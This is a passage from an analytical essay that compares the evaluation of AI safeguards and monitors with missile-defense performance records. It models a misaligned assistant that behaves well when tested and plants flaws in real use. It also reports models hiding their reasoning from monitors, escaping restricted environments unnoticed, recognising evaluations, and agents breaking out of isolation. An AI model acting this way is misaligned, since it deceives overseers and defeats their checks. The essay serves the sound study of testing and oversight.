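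(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

The best choice is p = 1/1,001. If the assistant can always tell tests from real use, it behaves perfectly in the tests and plants a flaw every time afterwards. The table compares the three cases. Its last column is calculated from the company's initial 50%.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Flaws planted if released | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
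|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% habit | 0.004% | 100 | Under 0.005% |
| Strategic, can't recognize tests | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Strategic, always recognizes tests | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The middle row shows that realistic tests are valuable even against a strategic opponent. They catch the misaligned assistant 63% of the time and, if it gets through, limit it to one flaw in 1,000 uses. Doubling the number of tests wouldn't catch it more often, because the assistant would halve its rate of misbehavior and still pass 37% of the time. But it would then plant only five flaws.

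Real systems will probably fall between the last two rows, with occasional clues about whether they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues show that the value of adding tests depends on the kind of clue. If real use sometimes contains a clue that could never appear in a test, a misaligned assistant can do best by behaving well until it sees that clue. Adding tests is then useless, because the assistant never misbehaves in them. If tests often contain clues but real use doesn't, the assistant does best to misbehave when it sees none. A few sufficiently realistic tests can then catch it, and adding more helps.

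Testers therefore have to remove signs of artificiality from the tests and also look for features of real use that the tests lack, such as live payments or a customer's genuine files. They then have to either reproduce those features or restrict use to what they have tested. Companies can also closely review a random sample of real sessions, so that even a system that can distinguish real use from tests can't predict whether its work will be checked.

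These calculations depend on invented preferences, and a small change in those preferences can overturn the results. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, an assistant that gained even a thousandth as much from an honest answer as from a planted flaw would do best never to plant one, because it would have too much to lose by failing the tests. The model also assumes that the company recognizes every flaw it sees, so passing the tests doesn't rule out flaws that pass for honest mistakes or that nobody notices. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading such models as predictions. They use them to expose the assumptions in a safety argument. The naive argument assumes that the assistant has a fixed habit, which is a poor assumption about an opponent that adapts.

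### Harder models to watch

Many monitors read an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

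*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, says that recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it could do so only with 6-minute problems. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when testers tell them to. In simulations where testers told models to leave a restricted environment, some recent models were much more likely than earlier ones to do so without alerting a monitor that had access only to their actions.

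These results measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do such things unprompted in ordinary use. The simulation results also exclude runs in which the model refused. One of the most successful models, a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, refused in nearly two thirds of its runs. The monitors still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

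Such results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That leaves testers only about 4% of runs for comparison, and the model may have had the thought in some of those without writing it down.

In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) finds that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. Pachocki calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, even with the same monitor.

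Outsiders usually have to judge a company's monitors from what the company publishes. When METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with models pursuing goals of their own, it also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company's overall assessment of the risk, but those examples led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

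Readers can't check those examples. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report instead of testing the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it made no redactions. Because Anthropic could have blocked a critical finding, that finding deserves more weight than a favorable one would. It suggests that a company should release a monitor's misses along with its score, or let an outside body see them if publishing them would help attackers.

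### What an account reveals over many tries

The strongest argument for monitors is that attackers usually have to fail many times before they succeed. AISI's automated attack on deployed classifiers, for example, used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary user who sent as many rejected requests might have been banned long before the attack worked.

Suppose a monitor flags only 10% of harmful attempts, and so would look nearly useless in a test on single exchanges. An attacker who needs 300 attempts to develop an attack would trigger about 30 flags. An innocent user with 300 sessions and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session would trigger 0.3 on average. If the company investigates every account with five or more flags, it will almost certainly investigate the attacker, but only about one in 65,000 such innocent users.

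That calculation treats false alarms as independent, which they aren't. A toxicologist or a crime novelist will repeatedly look suspicious for the same innocent reason. If the monitor flags 2% of such a person's sessions, the chance of at least five flags in 300 sessions is about 72%. An investigation therefore shouldn't lead automatically to a ban, and testers should include people with unusual but legitimate work in the harmless sample.

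Testing this kind of monitoring requires complete attack histories, including failed attempts, in order. Testers can have a red team develop attacks from scratch on ordinary accounts that the company is free to close, then record how many attempts the team made before the first investigation and whether the attack already worked by then. They should also test whether the company can connect accounts that belong to the same person, because a threshold of five flags per account is of little use if an attacker spreads the attempts over a hundred accounts.

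Monitoring accounts works much better against people who develop attacks than against people who copy them. Someone who buys a finished method may need only one try, which a monitor with a 10% detection rate would miss nine times out of ten. Catching the developer can still protect against buyers if the company acts before the method is for sale.

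## Comparing test results with performance in real use

Field evidence can help check test results because the opponent chooses the tactics in a real attack. But wars and commercial AI services aren't run as experiments, records are patchy, and the people who count the successes often helped build the safeguard. GMD has never been used in combat. Patriot, an American system for defending against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, was first used in combat in 1991, and eight years later experts were still arguing about how well it had performed.

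### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

About 80 Iraqi Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia during the war. Patriot crews engaged about 44 of them, meaning they fired at least one interceptor at each. These estimates come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by members of a panel that the American Physical Society had appointed. A Patriot of that time exploded near its target and sprayed it with metal pellets, but it had to be within about 5 to 10 meters to have a good chance of destroying the warhead.

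Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, while President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42. Officials later lowered their figures.

| Date | Official figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96% | Overall success |
| May 1991 | 69% | Overall success |
| April 1992 | 59% | Overall success (40% in Israel, 70% in Saudi Arabia) |
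| April 1992 | 25% | Warheads that the Army had high confidence Patriot had destroyed or disabled |

The early claims relied partly on the system's own displays. A Patriot control station reported a probable kill if the interceptor exploded about where the computer had calculated the target would be. According to the program's chief engineer, the system would record a kill even if the interceptor exploded at up to six times the required distance, where it had little or no chance of destroying the warhead.

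The Army's later assessment relied heavily on ground damage. In GAO testimony titled *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) said that one of the assessment's two main sources credited Patriot with destroying a warhead unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground, although some units never looked. For Saudi Arabia, that source drew on 24 days of work by one engineer, who reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after people had filled in the craters. The other source was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls. In several cases, the number of warheads that Patriot crews had reported destroying exceeded the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

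A warhead's failure to explode doesn't prove that a Patriot hit it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* notes that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also landed as duds or burned only partially. If a Patriot had engaged one of these, the Army would have cited the same result as evidence of a kill. Unengaged Scuds are therefore a useful comparison group, like the undefended model in an AI test.

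GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed or disabled a Scud's warhead in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four. Strong evidence meant, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. For another 16%, there was only weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close to the Scud.

The 9% is the share of engagements with good evidence of success, though people often quote it as Patriot's success rate. The true rate could be higher, because a warhead that Patriot destroyed over the desert might leave nothing to find. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine the true rate didn't exist. Crews had not routinely run recording devices, apparently because they feared the devices would cause malfunctions.

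### What the television cameras recorded

Theodore Postol, who later challenged TRW's claims about its software, and his colleague George Lewis used news footage instead. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), they analyzed 33 attempts by single interceptors, about 38% of all such attempts in the war. They found many clear misses and no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

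Critics of the video analysis objected that television footage was too crude to measure Patriot's success. A news camera records 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves about 70 meters between frames. The footage also flattens three dimensions into two. Experts whom GAO consulted for *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) agreed that such videos couldn't show how many Scuds Patriot had hit, although GAO didn't do its own technical review of the videos.

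The videos had too few frames per second to measure near misses, but they could show large ones. Air stops a Patriot's fireball almost at once, so the fireball marks a fixed point in the sky. In one engagement over Riyadh, the Scud was about nine frames' travel past that point when the fireball first appeared, or roughly 630 meters if the Patriot exploded near the Scud's path. A one-frame error would change this distance by 70 meters, which would still leave the Scud far outside the effective range of the Patriot's pellets, about 10 meters. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only if the Scud was at least about three frames' travel from the fireball. Sullivan and colleagues examined nine criticisms of the video analysis and rejected most of them, and they thought the Army should have used the videos.

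Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) made a better argument in their response to that review. Two of them worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, and the third was a physicist. They took the 29 engagements that Lewis and Postol had scored as failures and sorted them by the best evidence of failure in each. They accepted eight as failures because there was extensive damage on the ground. For another 12, the main evidence was a flash where something hit the ground, but they argued that a falling missile can produce a flash without its warhead exploding. By the panel's own figures, an intact Scud hitting the ground releases about twice as much energy as its exploding warhead. They added that in two engagements where the video showed only misses, searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot parts or holes from Patriot fragments in it. If so, the video method can mistake a hit for a miss.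 Outsiders couldn't compare the two methods case by case, because the Army's scores for individual engagements were still secret.

Patriot had eight undisputed failures in 44 engagements, so it succeeded at most 82% of the time, which refutes the first official figure of 96%. If Lewis and Postol were right about all their cases, it had at most 15 to 17 successes, or less than 40%. The Army's 59% figure therefore depends on how one interprets the disputed flashes and misses. Israeli officials judged Patriot more harshly than either side's calculations required. Moshe Arens, the wartime defense minister, said that it had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

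### Decoys that nobody designed

Iraq had increased the range of its Scuds from 300 kilometers to about 600 by cutting the warhead from roughly 1,000 kilograms to 300 and lengthening the fuel tanks. The modified missiles were less stable than the original and reentered the atmosphere faster, and they typically broke up on the way down. Patriot's radar then picked up a warhead followed by a stream of debris. Some Scuds also seem to have fallen in a corkscrew path, which made them harder to hit.

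Iraq probably didn't intend this, but the debris worked much like decoys. The House committee found that crews fired at least 45% of the war's 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. Drag eventually separates the pieces. Sullivan and colleagues calculate that a warhead section falls from 11 kilometers in about 10 seconds, while an empty fuel tank takes 25 to 50. But the videos often show a Scud breaking up between the first interceptor's explosion and the second's, which left the system very little time to tell the pieces apart.

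This countermeasure came from poor engineering, so a threat model based on the opponent's intentions would have missed it. The Army had upgraded Patriot to stop Soviet missiles, which were slower and held together better than the ones it faced. Testers should therefore include clumsy and broken versions of an attack as well as clever ones. Tests of AI filters should likewise include misspelled, machine-translated or half-copied jailbreaks, which may appear in real use even though no professional red team would write them.

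### Ukraine and the modified Iskander

Russia's missile campaign against Ukraine is a better example of deliberate adaptation, because both sides have had years to learn. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report that Russia had probably modified the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal to follow a normal path before diving steeply or maneuvering in ways that confused the Patriot system. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September.

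The result of this before-and-after comparison depends on the months chosen. The table's 2025 figures come from *Iskander*, an analysis by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Its 2026 figures come from two issues of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's newsletter *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, Vol XVIII (Welsch, 2026) and an earlier issue (Konrad Adenauer Foundation, 2026), and from a news report by 24 Канал (2026).

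| Period | Launched | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| October 1–24, 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| January to March 2026 | – | – | 37% |
| April 2026 | – | – | 17% |
| May 2026 | 92 | – | 26% |
| June 2026 | 94 | – | 41% |
| September to November 2026 | 331 (estimate) | 26 | 8% |

Ukraine's defense was half as effective in October 2025 as in the preceding summer, but slightly more effective than in the first months of 2025. The sources also disagree. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation gives 44% for August 2025 rather than RUSI's 37%, which covers four months. They don't all count the same missiles either, since the last row includes hypersonic ones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's monthly summary, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), lists 11 Iskander-M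 and KN-23 missiles shot down but not how many Russia launched. The 331 launches in the last row are an estimate by open-source researchers.

RUSI considers three explanations for the drop in 2025. First, the missiles may have come in on a steeper path, and so faster. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile going twice as fast could turn four times as hard. This is plausible, though the newest Patriot interceptors have hit faster targets in tests. Second, the missiles may have had better decoys, which would fit reports of a software upgrade, but RUSI found no concrete evidence of them. Third, the salvos may have been larger or better coordinated. RUSI thinks this is an unlikely cause, because Ukraine had faced such salvos from the start and seemed to do better against big ones.

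A shortage of interceptors explains much of the change in the interception rate in 2026. The rate rose to nearly 40% in January, possibly after a delivery of Patriot interceptors, and fell in April after the conflict with Iran had used up many of them. Over three large attacks between June 15 and July 6, it fell from 44% to 17% and then to zero. Welsch attributes this drop to depleted stocks, and Russia could hardly have redesigned its missiles that quickly.

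To tell whether Russia's adaptation or a shortage of interceptors was responsible, analysts would need to know how many interceptors Ukraine fired. Adaptation would make each interceptor miss more often, whereas a shortage would mean that Ukraine fired fewer interceptors but each hit about as often as before. Ukraine has good reason to keep those numbers secret, so the public rates show that more missiles got through, but not how much Russia's adaptation contributed.

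The successes were also uneven, which the overall rates don't show. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of 50 attacks, and six attacks accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. If every missile had independently faced a 37% chance of interception, and every attack had been the same size, Ukraine would have intercepted nothing in only about a fifth of the attacks, rather than 72%. One reason for the difference is that Ukraine had only about six Patriot batteries, so many targets had no protection. For estimating uncertainty, the sample is therefore closer to 50 attacks than to 179 missiles.

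### Which missiles count

A defense that can predict where missiles will land often ignores those headed for empty ground, to save interceptors. The same attack can therefore have several correct success rates, and an official can choose whichever suits the argument. Suppose an enemy launches 100 missiles, of which 50 are heading for towns. The defense fires at those 50 and stops 40. It has stopped 80% of the missiles it fired at but only 40% of those launched, and 90% of those launched did no damage to a town.

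The US Army claimed a perfect record for Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that the analyst Victoria Samson called this "a wild twisting of the facts", since the Army's own study documented 23 Iraqi launches and nine intercepts, a rate of 39%. If Patriot crews fired at only nine missiles, they intercepted every missile they engaged. That would be a fair measure of the interceptor but not of how well it protected the troops.

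Ukrainian interception rates usually count every missile launched, even those aimed at places without a Patriot, so they can't be compared directly with an Israeli official's rate for missiles heading toward protected areas. A useful report would give the number of missiles launched, the number that threatened something, the number engaged, the number of interceptors fired and the number of missiles stopped.

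Success against regional missiles is also weak evidence of how well GMD would work. An intercontinental warhead travels more than three times as fast as a modified Scud, which reentered at about 2 kilometers per second. Drag helps Patriot distinguish warheads from lighter objects, but GMD works in space and doesn't have that help. The two systems also use different interceptors and crews. The Navy's SM-3 record is somewhat more relevant because that interceptor also hits its targets in space, but it has mostly faced shorter-range missiles.

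For this reason, DOT&E assesses the two kinds of defense separately. It counts the sustained operations of American regional defenses during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 as a capability demonstrated in real events. Those operations are evidence that crews and equipment can keep working under fire for days, but they don't change the office's assessment of GMD.

### Misuse that nobody notices

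The Army and its critics disagreed about how many warheads Patriot had destroyed, but everyone knew roughly how often Iraq had attacked. AI developers often don't know whether or how often their models have been attacked. Unlike a missile strike, which leaves a crater, a successful jailbreak may leave only an answer that one person reads in private. The company finds out if a monitor flags the conversation, the user boasts about it, or someone later traces a crime to the model.

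A lack of known misuse is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. Let d be the chance that the company eventually discovers any one successful misuse. If n have occurred, the chance that it has discovered none is (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 10%, this chance is still above 5% after 28 successful misuses. If d is 1%, it is still above 5% after nearly 300. A company can estimate how much its monitors contribute to d by testing them with staged misuse. For missile strikes on a city, d is close to 100%, so the absence of known strikes is strong evidence that none occurred.

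AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned and campaigns they have disrupted. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Such a report is good evidence that a particular tactic works outside the laboratory, and testers should include that tactic in their tests. But it can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar groups went unnoticed. If a later report lists fewer cases, the safeguards may have improved, or attackers may have learned to hide or switched to a model whose weights anyone can download.

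A company can roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding it. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose a monitor finds 40 malicious accounts, and tips from police, victims and other companies identify 20, including five the monitor had already found. The monitor caught a quarter of the accounts in the outside sample. If it catches a quarter of all malicious accounts, there are about 160, and the company knows of only 55. Real estimates would probably be too low, because an attacker careful enough to avoid the monitor is also less likely to leave victims who complain, but even a low estimate is more useful than a count of bans alone.

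Bounties fall between a test and field evidence. The attackers choose their own methods, as criminals do, but the company learns only what they decide to submit. Somebody who can sell a jailbreak for $100,000 has little reason to submit it for Anthropic's top contest reward of $35,000. A lack of submissions is therefore mainly evidence that attackers haven't found methods worth less than the reward, and very little evidence about methods that a government or a criminal group would pay more for.

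Incident disclosures are similarly biased toward what outsiders can see. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in August. An organization that discovers an intruder has its own reasons to investigate and speak publicly. When the only evidence is in a developer's logs, outsiders depend on the developer to look for it, recognize it and disclose it. That process may take months, as it did with the January 2026 break-in by one of Anthropic's models.

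### Keeping the evidence current

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, the system was searching for the missile in the wrong place.

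The Army had received a warning two weeks before the attack. Israeli data showed that after the system had run for eight hours, the target had shifted by 20% of the *range gate*, the part of the sky where the radar expects to find it next. The target should be in the center, so a shift of 50% puts it at the edge, which takes 20 hours at a steady rate. Running the system for a day or two in a test would have revealed the danger, and restarting it regularly would have avoided it. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

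Field results go out of date, just as test results do. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the war, so a result from January might no longer have applied in February. In 1999, Stein and colleagues argued that the debate had almost no bearing on the then-current Patriot, which had gone through two major upgrades. They had a point, but the upgrades needed new evidence.

Testers can keep the evidence current with a fixed routine:

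1. Record the exact version of the defense with every test result and every field incident, along with the attacker's tools and tactics. Otherwise nobody can tell later which results still apply.
2. After any change to the defense, rerun the fixed attack set and the harmless sample. If the change affects how the defense recognizes attacks, or what an attacker can see of it, repeat the adaptive test too.
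3. When attackers get better tools, such as a stronger AI model or a newly published jailbreak method, repeat the adaptive test with those tools even if the defense hasn't changed.
4. When a new tactic appears in real use, reproduce it first and then vary it. A patch that stops the exact prompt or flight path from the incident may not stop the next version.
5. Compare the test result with field results for the same version, the same kind of attacker and the same denominator. If the defense does worse in the field, look for a tactic that the test left out. If it does better, check for failures that nobody noticed before celebrating.
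6. Give every result an expiry date, so that a system which appears unchanged still gets a new test. Opponents may have changed without showing it.

The Missile Defense Agency already does part of this. According to DOT&E, in fiscal 2025 the agency extensively analyzed how its systems had performed in real events, and used the analysis to improve software and identify features that its test program should add. Because flight tests are expensive, the agency has to rely on ground tests for most software updates and save flight tests for changes to how the interceptor finds its target.

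AI developers can retest much more often, but outside testers need time and access to do it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some of them now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single connection shared with other testers that limits how many requests they can send. A developer could let outside testers keep working after the release so that they can rerun their attacks on each update. Until they have tested an update, the developer should present the earlier result as applying only to the earlier version.

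## Deciding how much confidence the evidence supports

Testers can always run another test, but a company must eventually decide whether to release its model, and a government whether to put its interceptors in silos. However many attacks have failed by then, the next one could work, and one success is enough to refute a claim that the system is secure.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can refute a claim that a safeguard is sufficient, but not a claim that it is necessary. Refuting the second claim would require pointing to a system that is secure without the safeguard, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Safeguards therefore pile up, because each new attack is a reason to add one, but years without an attack are not a reason to remove one. Threat models have the same bias. A break will eventually reveal an ability that designers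 wrongly assumed attackers lacked, but designers may never find out that they assumed an ability nobody has.

The problem affects critics as well as developers. Herley used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the prediction that somebody will guess it, because somebody still could tomorrow. A prediction that a filter will fail "eventually" can't be refuted either, however long the filter works.

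Both sides can avoid this problem by making claims that could be proven wrong. Herley's argument applies to predictions with no time limit, and he accepts that people can check whether a system meets a list of stated goals. The claim drafted earlier for Fable 5 can be checked because it specifies an opponent, a budget and a period of 30 days, after which everyone would know whether the safeguards had held. But such a claim covers only the opponent it specifies. An attacker can, as Herley puts it, step outside the model, and testing whether a system meets its stated goals doesn't show that those goals were the right ones.

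*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that researchers improve security claims through counterexamples, much as scientists revise theories and mathematicians repair theorems. This is sensible, but a developer can also narrow a claim until it no longer covers any attack that has worked so far. A revised claim should therefore increase confidence only if it holds up against new attacks.

### Building a safety case

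A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British Ministry of Defence standard. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain also have to write safety cases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) divides the evaluation into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan together justify the decision.

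Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, carried out these steps for an imaginary developer. Their opponent is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the guarded AI assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold, T. It depends on three others:

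- The assistant can't raise the risk above T in any way except by helping such novices along one known route.
- With the safeguards in place, and with a developer who responds to new attacks, help along that route keeps the risk below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

Most of the work goes into the second claim. Red team members try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how long it takes. When the developer would have closed a member's account, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead, because closing the account would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account, and the developer bases the penalty on that time.

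The developer then has to convert hours of delay into risk. Clymer and colleagues use this formula:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long novices persist, and p(t) the chance of success for a novice who persists for time t. Safeguards work by stretching time. If a novice needs 30 days to get enough answers from an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 60, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 90 days. The *uplift* is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

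Suppose 20 novices try each year, and each has no chance of success before getting 300 answers and a 10% chance after. With an unguarded model, getting 300 answers takes 30 days and half of the novices last that long, so an average of one succeeds per year. With safeguards, it takes 90 days and only one in 20 lasts that long, so the average falls to 0.1 per year. If an average of 0.02 per year would have succeeded without any AI, the safeguarded model's uplift is 0.08 successes per year.

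But if one novice in five would keep trying for 90 days, the average is 0.4 successes a year, even though the red team's results haven't changed. No red team can measure how patient future criminals will be. The example relies on expert judgment for this and many other inputs. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. They compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

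After release, the red team keeps attacking, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above T. Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removed all protection. The risk took three months to cross T because novices still needed time to use the answers. The simulation assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't attract more novices, which is doubtful if it makes the news. A month would also be much too long if somebody could do serious harm with a few answers in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

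A threshold also has to bind the developer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable while methods are this rough, but a safety case loses much of its purpose if the developer can go ahead without one.

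### Three results and what they support

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon, and has three pieces of evidence that its safeguards work. Its filter stopped all 2,000 prompts in a static attack set. Experts spent 1,700 hours attacking the filter without finding a universal jailbreak. The developer has blocked every new attack within three days of learning about it.

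| Evidence | Claim it supports | Assumption that could break the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 static attacks, no success | People who copy known attacks seldom get through | Copied attacks resemble the set, and those prompts work on the model without the filter |
| 1,700 expert hours, no universal jailbreak | People like these experts need hundreds of hours to find one | Future attackers have similar skill and methods and face the same version |
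| Three-day response | A jailbreak soon stops working once the developer knows about it | The developer hears about new attacks quickly, and each repair also stops reworded versions |

Using the bounds calculated earlier, the static result implies a success rate of at most about 0.15% per try, and the expert result implies an average time to a universal jailbreak of at least 570 hours. The developer can't simply multiply these numbers, because they describe different attackers.

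A chemist who knows nothing about jailbreaks has to wait for someone else to publish or sell one, so the developer's response time provides most of the protection. If the developer hears of a jailbreak after a week and closes it in three days, the chemist has ten days of free use. That is too short for a project that needs 30 days, but three such jailbreaks in a row would be enough. A chemist who works with a skilled jailbreaker can keep the method private, so the developer may never hear of it and start on a fix. The expert hours are the only direct evidence about that pair, and they provide no direct evidence about a jailbreaker with a new kind of attack.

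The developer also hasn't shown that the filter covers every route into the model, that narrow jailbreaks would give too little help to matter, or that the model is harmless in other respects. Before adding more expert hours, it should try the 2,000 prompts on the unguarded model and check that the filter covers every route. Either check could take a day and overturn the whole case, while doubling the 570-hour figure would take another 1,700 hours of failed attacks.

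If the missing checks succeed, the evidence could justify releasing the model when misuse takes weeks of work with it and the developer can withdraw access. The evidence would not be enough if someone could complete the weapon with one correct answer from the model.

### Fielding a defense that nobody has proved

Decision-makers often can't wait for a good safety case. The Bush administration argued that GMD was better than no defense and that using the system would help them learn. Supporters of missile defense add that even a defense that may not work makes an attacker unsure of success.

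A weak defense can be worse than none if having it makes attacks more likely. A defense that stops a share b of attacks reduces expected harm only if it makes an attack less than 1 / (1 − b) times as likely as it would be without the defense. A defense that stops half of all attacks has no net benefit if it doubles the chance of an attack, and one that stops a fifth has none if it raises that chance by 25%.

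Uncertainty about whether missiles will get through a defense could make an attack less likely. If each missile independently has a 50% chance of getting through, an attacker needs five to be at least 95% sure that at least one will. A government with only two or three might give up on a surprise attack. But a small nuclear power usually wants missiles to deter the United States, and even a 50% chance of losing a city would deter most presidents.

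False confidence in missile defense could encourage an American first strike on North Korea, as in Panda and Narang's scenario. A president who knew that the 97% figure was unproven would have less reason to take that risk, so the harm comes largely from what officials say about the defense rather than from the interceptors.

Opponents also respond to defenses, as Britain did to Moscow's with Chevaline. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider as answers to American missile defense. Such responses can count as a success for the defense, because they cost the opponent money, or as a failure, because the opponent ends up with better weapons. Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway, so it is hard to establish how much American missile defense affected its programs.

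Deployment has taught GMD's operators less than the original argument implied. Keeping interceptors on alert can train crews and reveal corroded silos. But no enemy has fired at the system, so deployment has provided no direct evidence of how GMD would handle an enemy's decoys.

An AI safeguard should often be compared with not releasing the model, rather than with releasing it undefended. North Korea's missiles exist whether or not the United States deploys GMD, but the public can't misuse a new AI model until its developer releases it. The alternative to releasing it with a weak filter is usually to hold it back or limit it to trusted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Compared with holding it back, releasing it with a filter that stops 90% of misuse adds the risk from the other 10%. The developer can still argue that the model's benefits to millions of honest users outweigh this added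 risk, or that criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The second argument is strong when a model with downloadable weights is equally capable, but weak when the new model is the best in the world.

Jailbreakers also face less uncertainty than missile commanders, since they see at once whether the model answered. But they may not know whether the answer is correct or whether a monitor has flagged them, which is a reason for developers to keep the details of their monitoring secret.

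The case for deploying an unproven safeguard and learning from its use is stronger for AI than for missile defense. People attack a released model every day, and its developer can quickly use those attacks to improve the filter. However, attackers learn from the same exchanges, and the developer learns only from the failures it notices. Relying on an unproven safeguard is also much riskier when people can download the model's weights, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded weights.

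An unproven defense is therefore easiest to justify when the threat would exist without it and nobody takes extra risks because of it. GMD could meet both conditions if presidents treated it as a last resort. If a developer releases a dangerous model because it has a filter, the filter meets neither condition, so the developer needs stronger evidence before relying on it.

### Independent review

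Developers shouldn't be the only judges of that evidence. In 1983 Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, to support "fly before you buy," the principle that the military should test a weapon under realistic conditions before buying it in quantity. But in January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted the Missile Defense Agency from the Pentagon's normal process for setting requirements and acquiring weapons, so that the agency could develop and field defenses in steps.

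There was a reasonable case for this, because the normal process can take years and an adaptive opponent may have changed by the time the requirements are final. But a program without a fixed requirement can't fail to meet one, which is Herley's problem again. DOT&E continued to review missile defense and rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024, but the interceptors already in their silos stayed on duty.

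Outside reviewers of AI companies have had even less authority. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided its argument about *misalignment*, the danger that its models might pursue harmful goals of their own, into eight main claims. One limitation it listed was that models might recognize tests more often than it believed. The company concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

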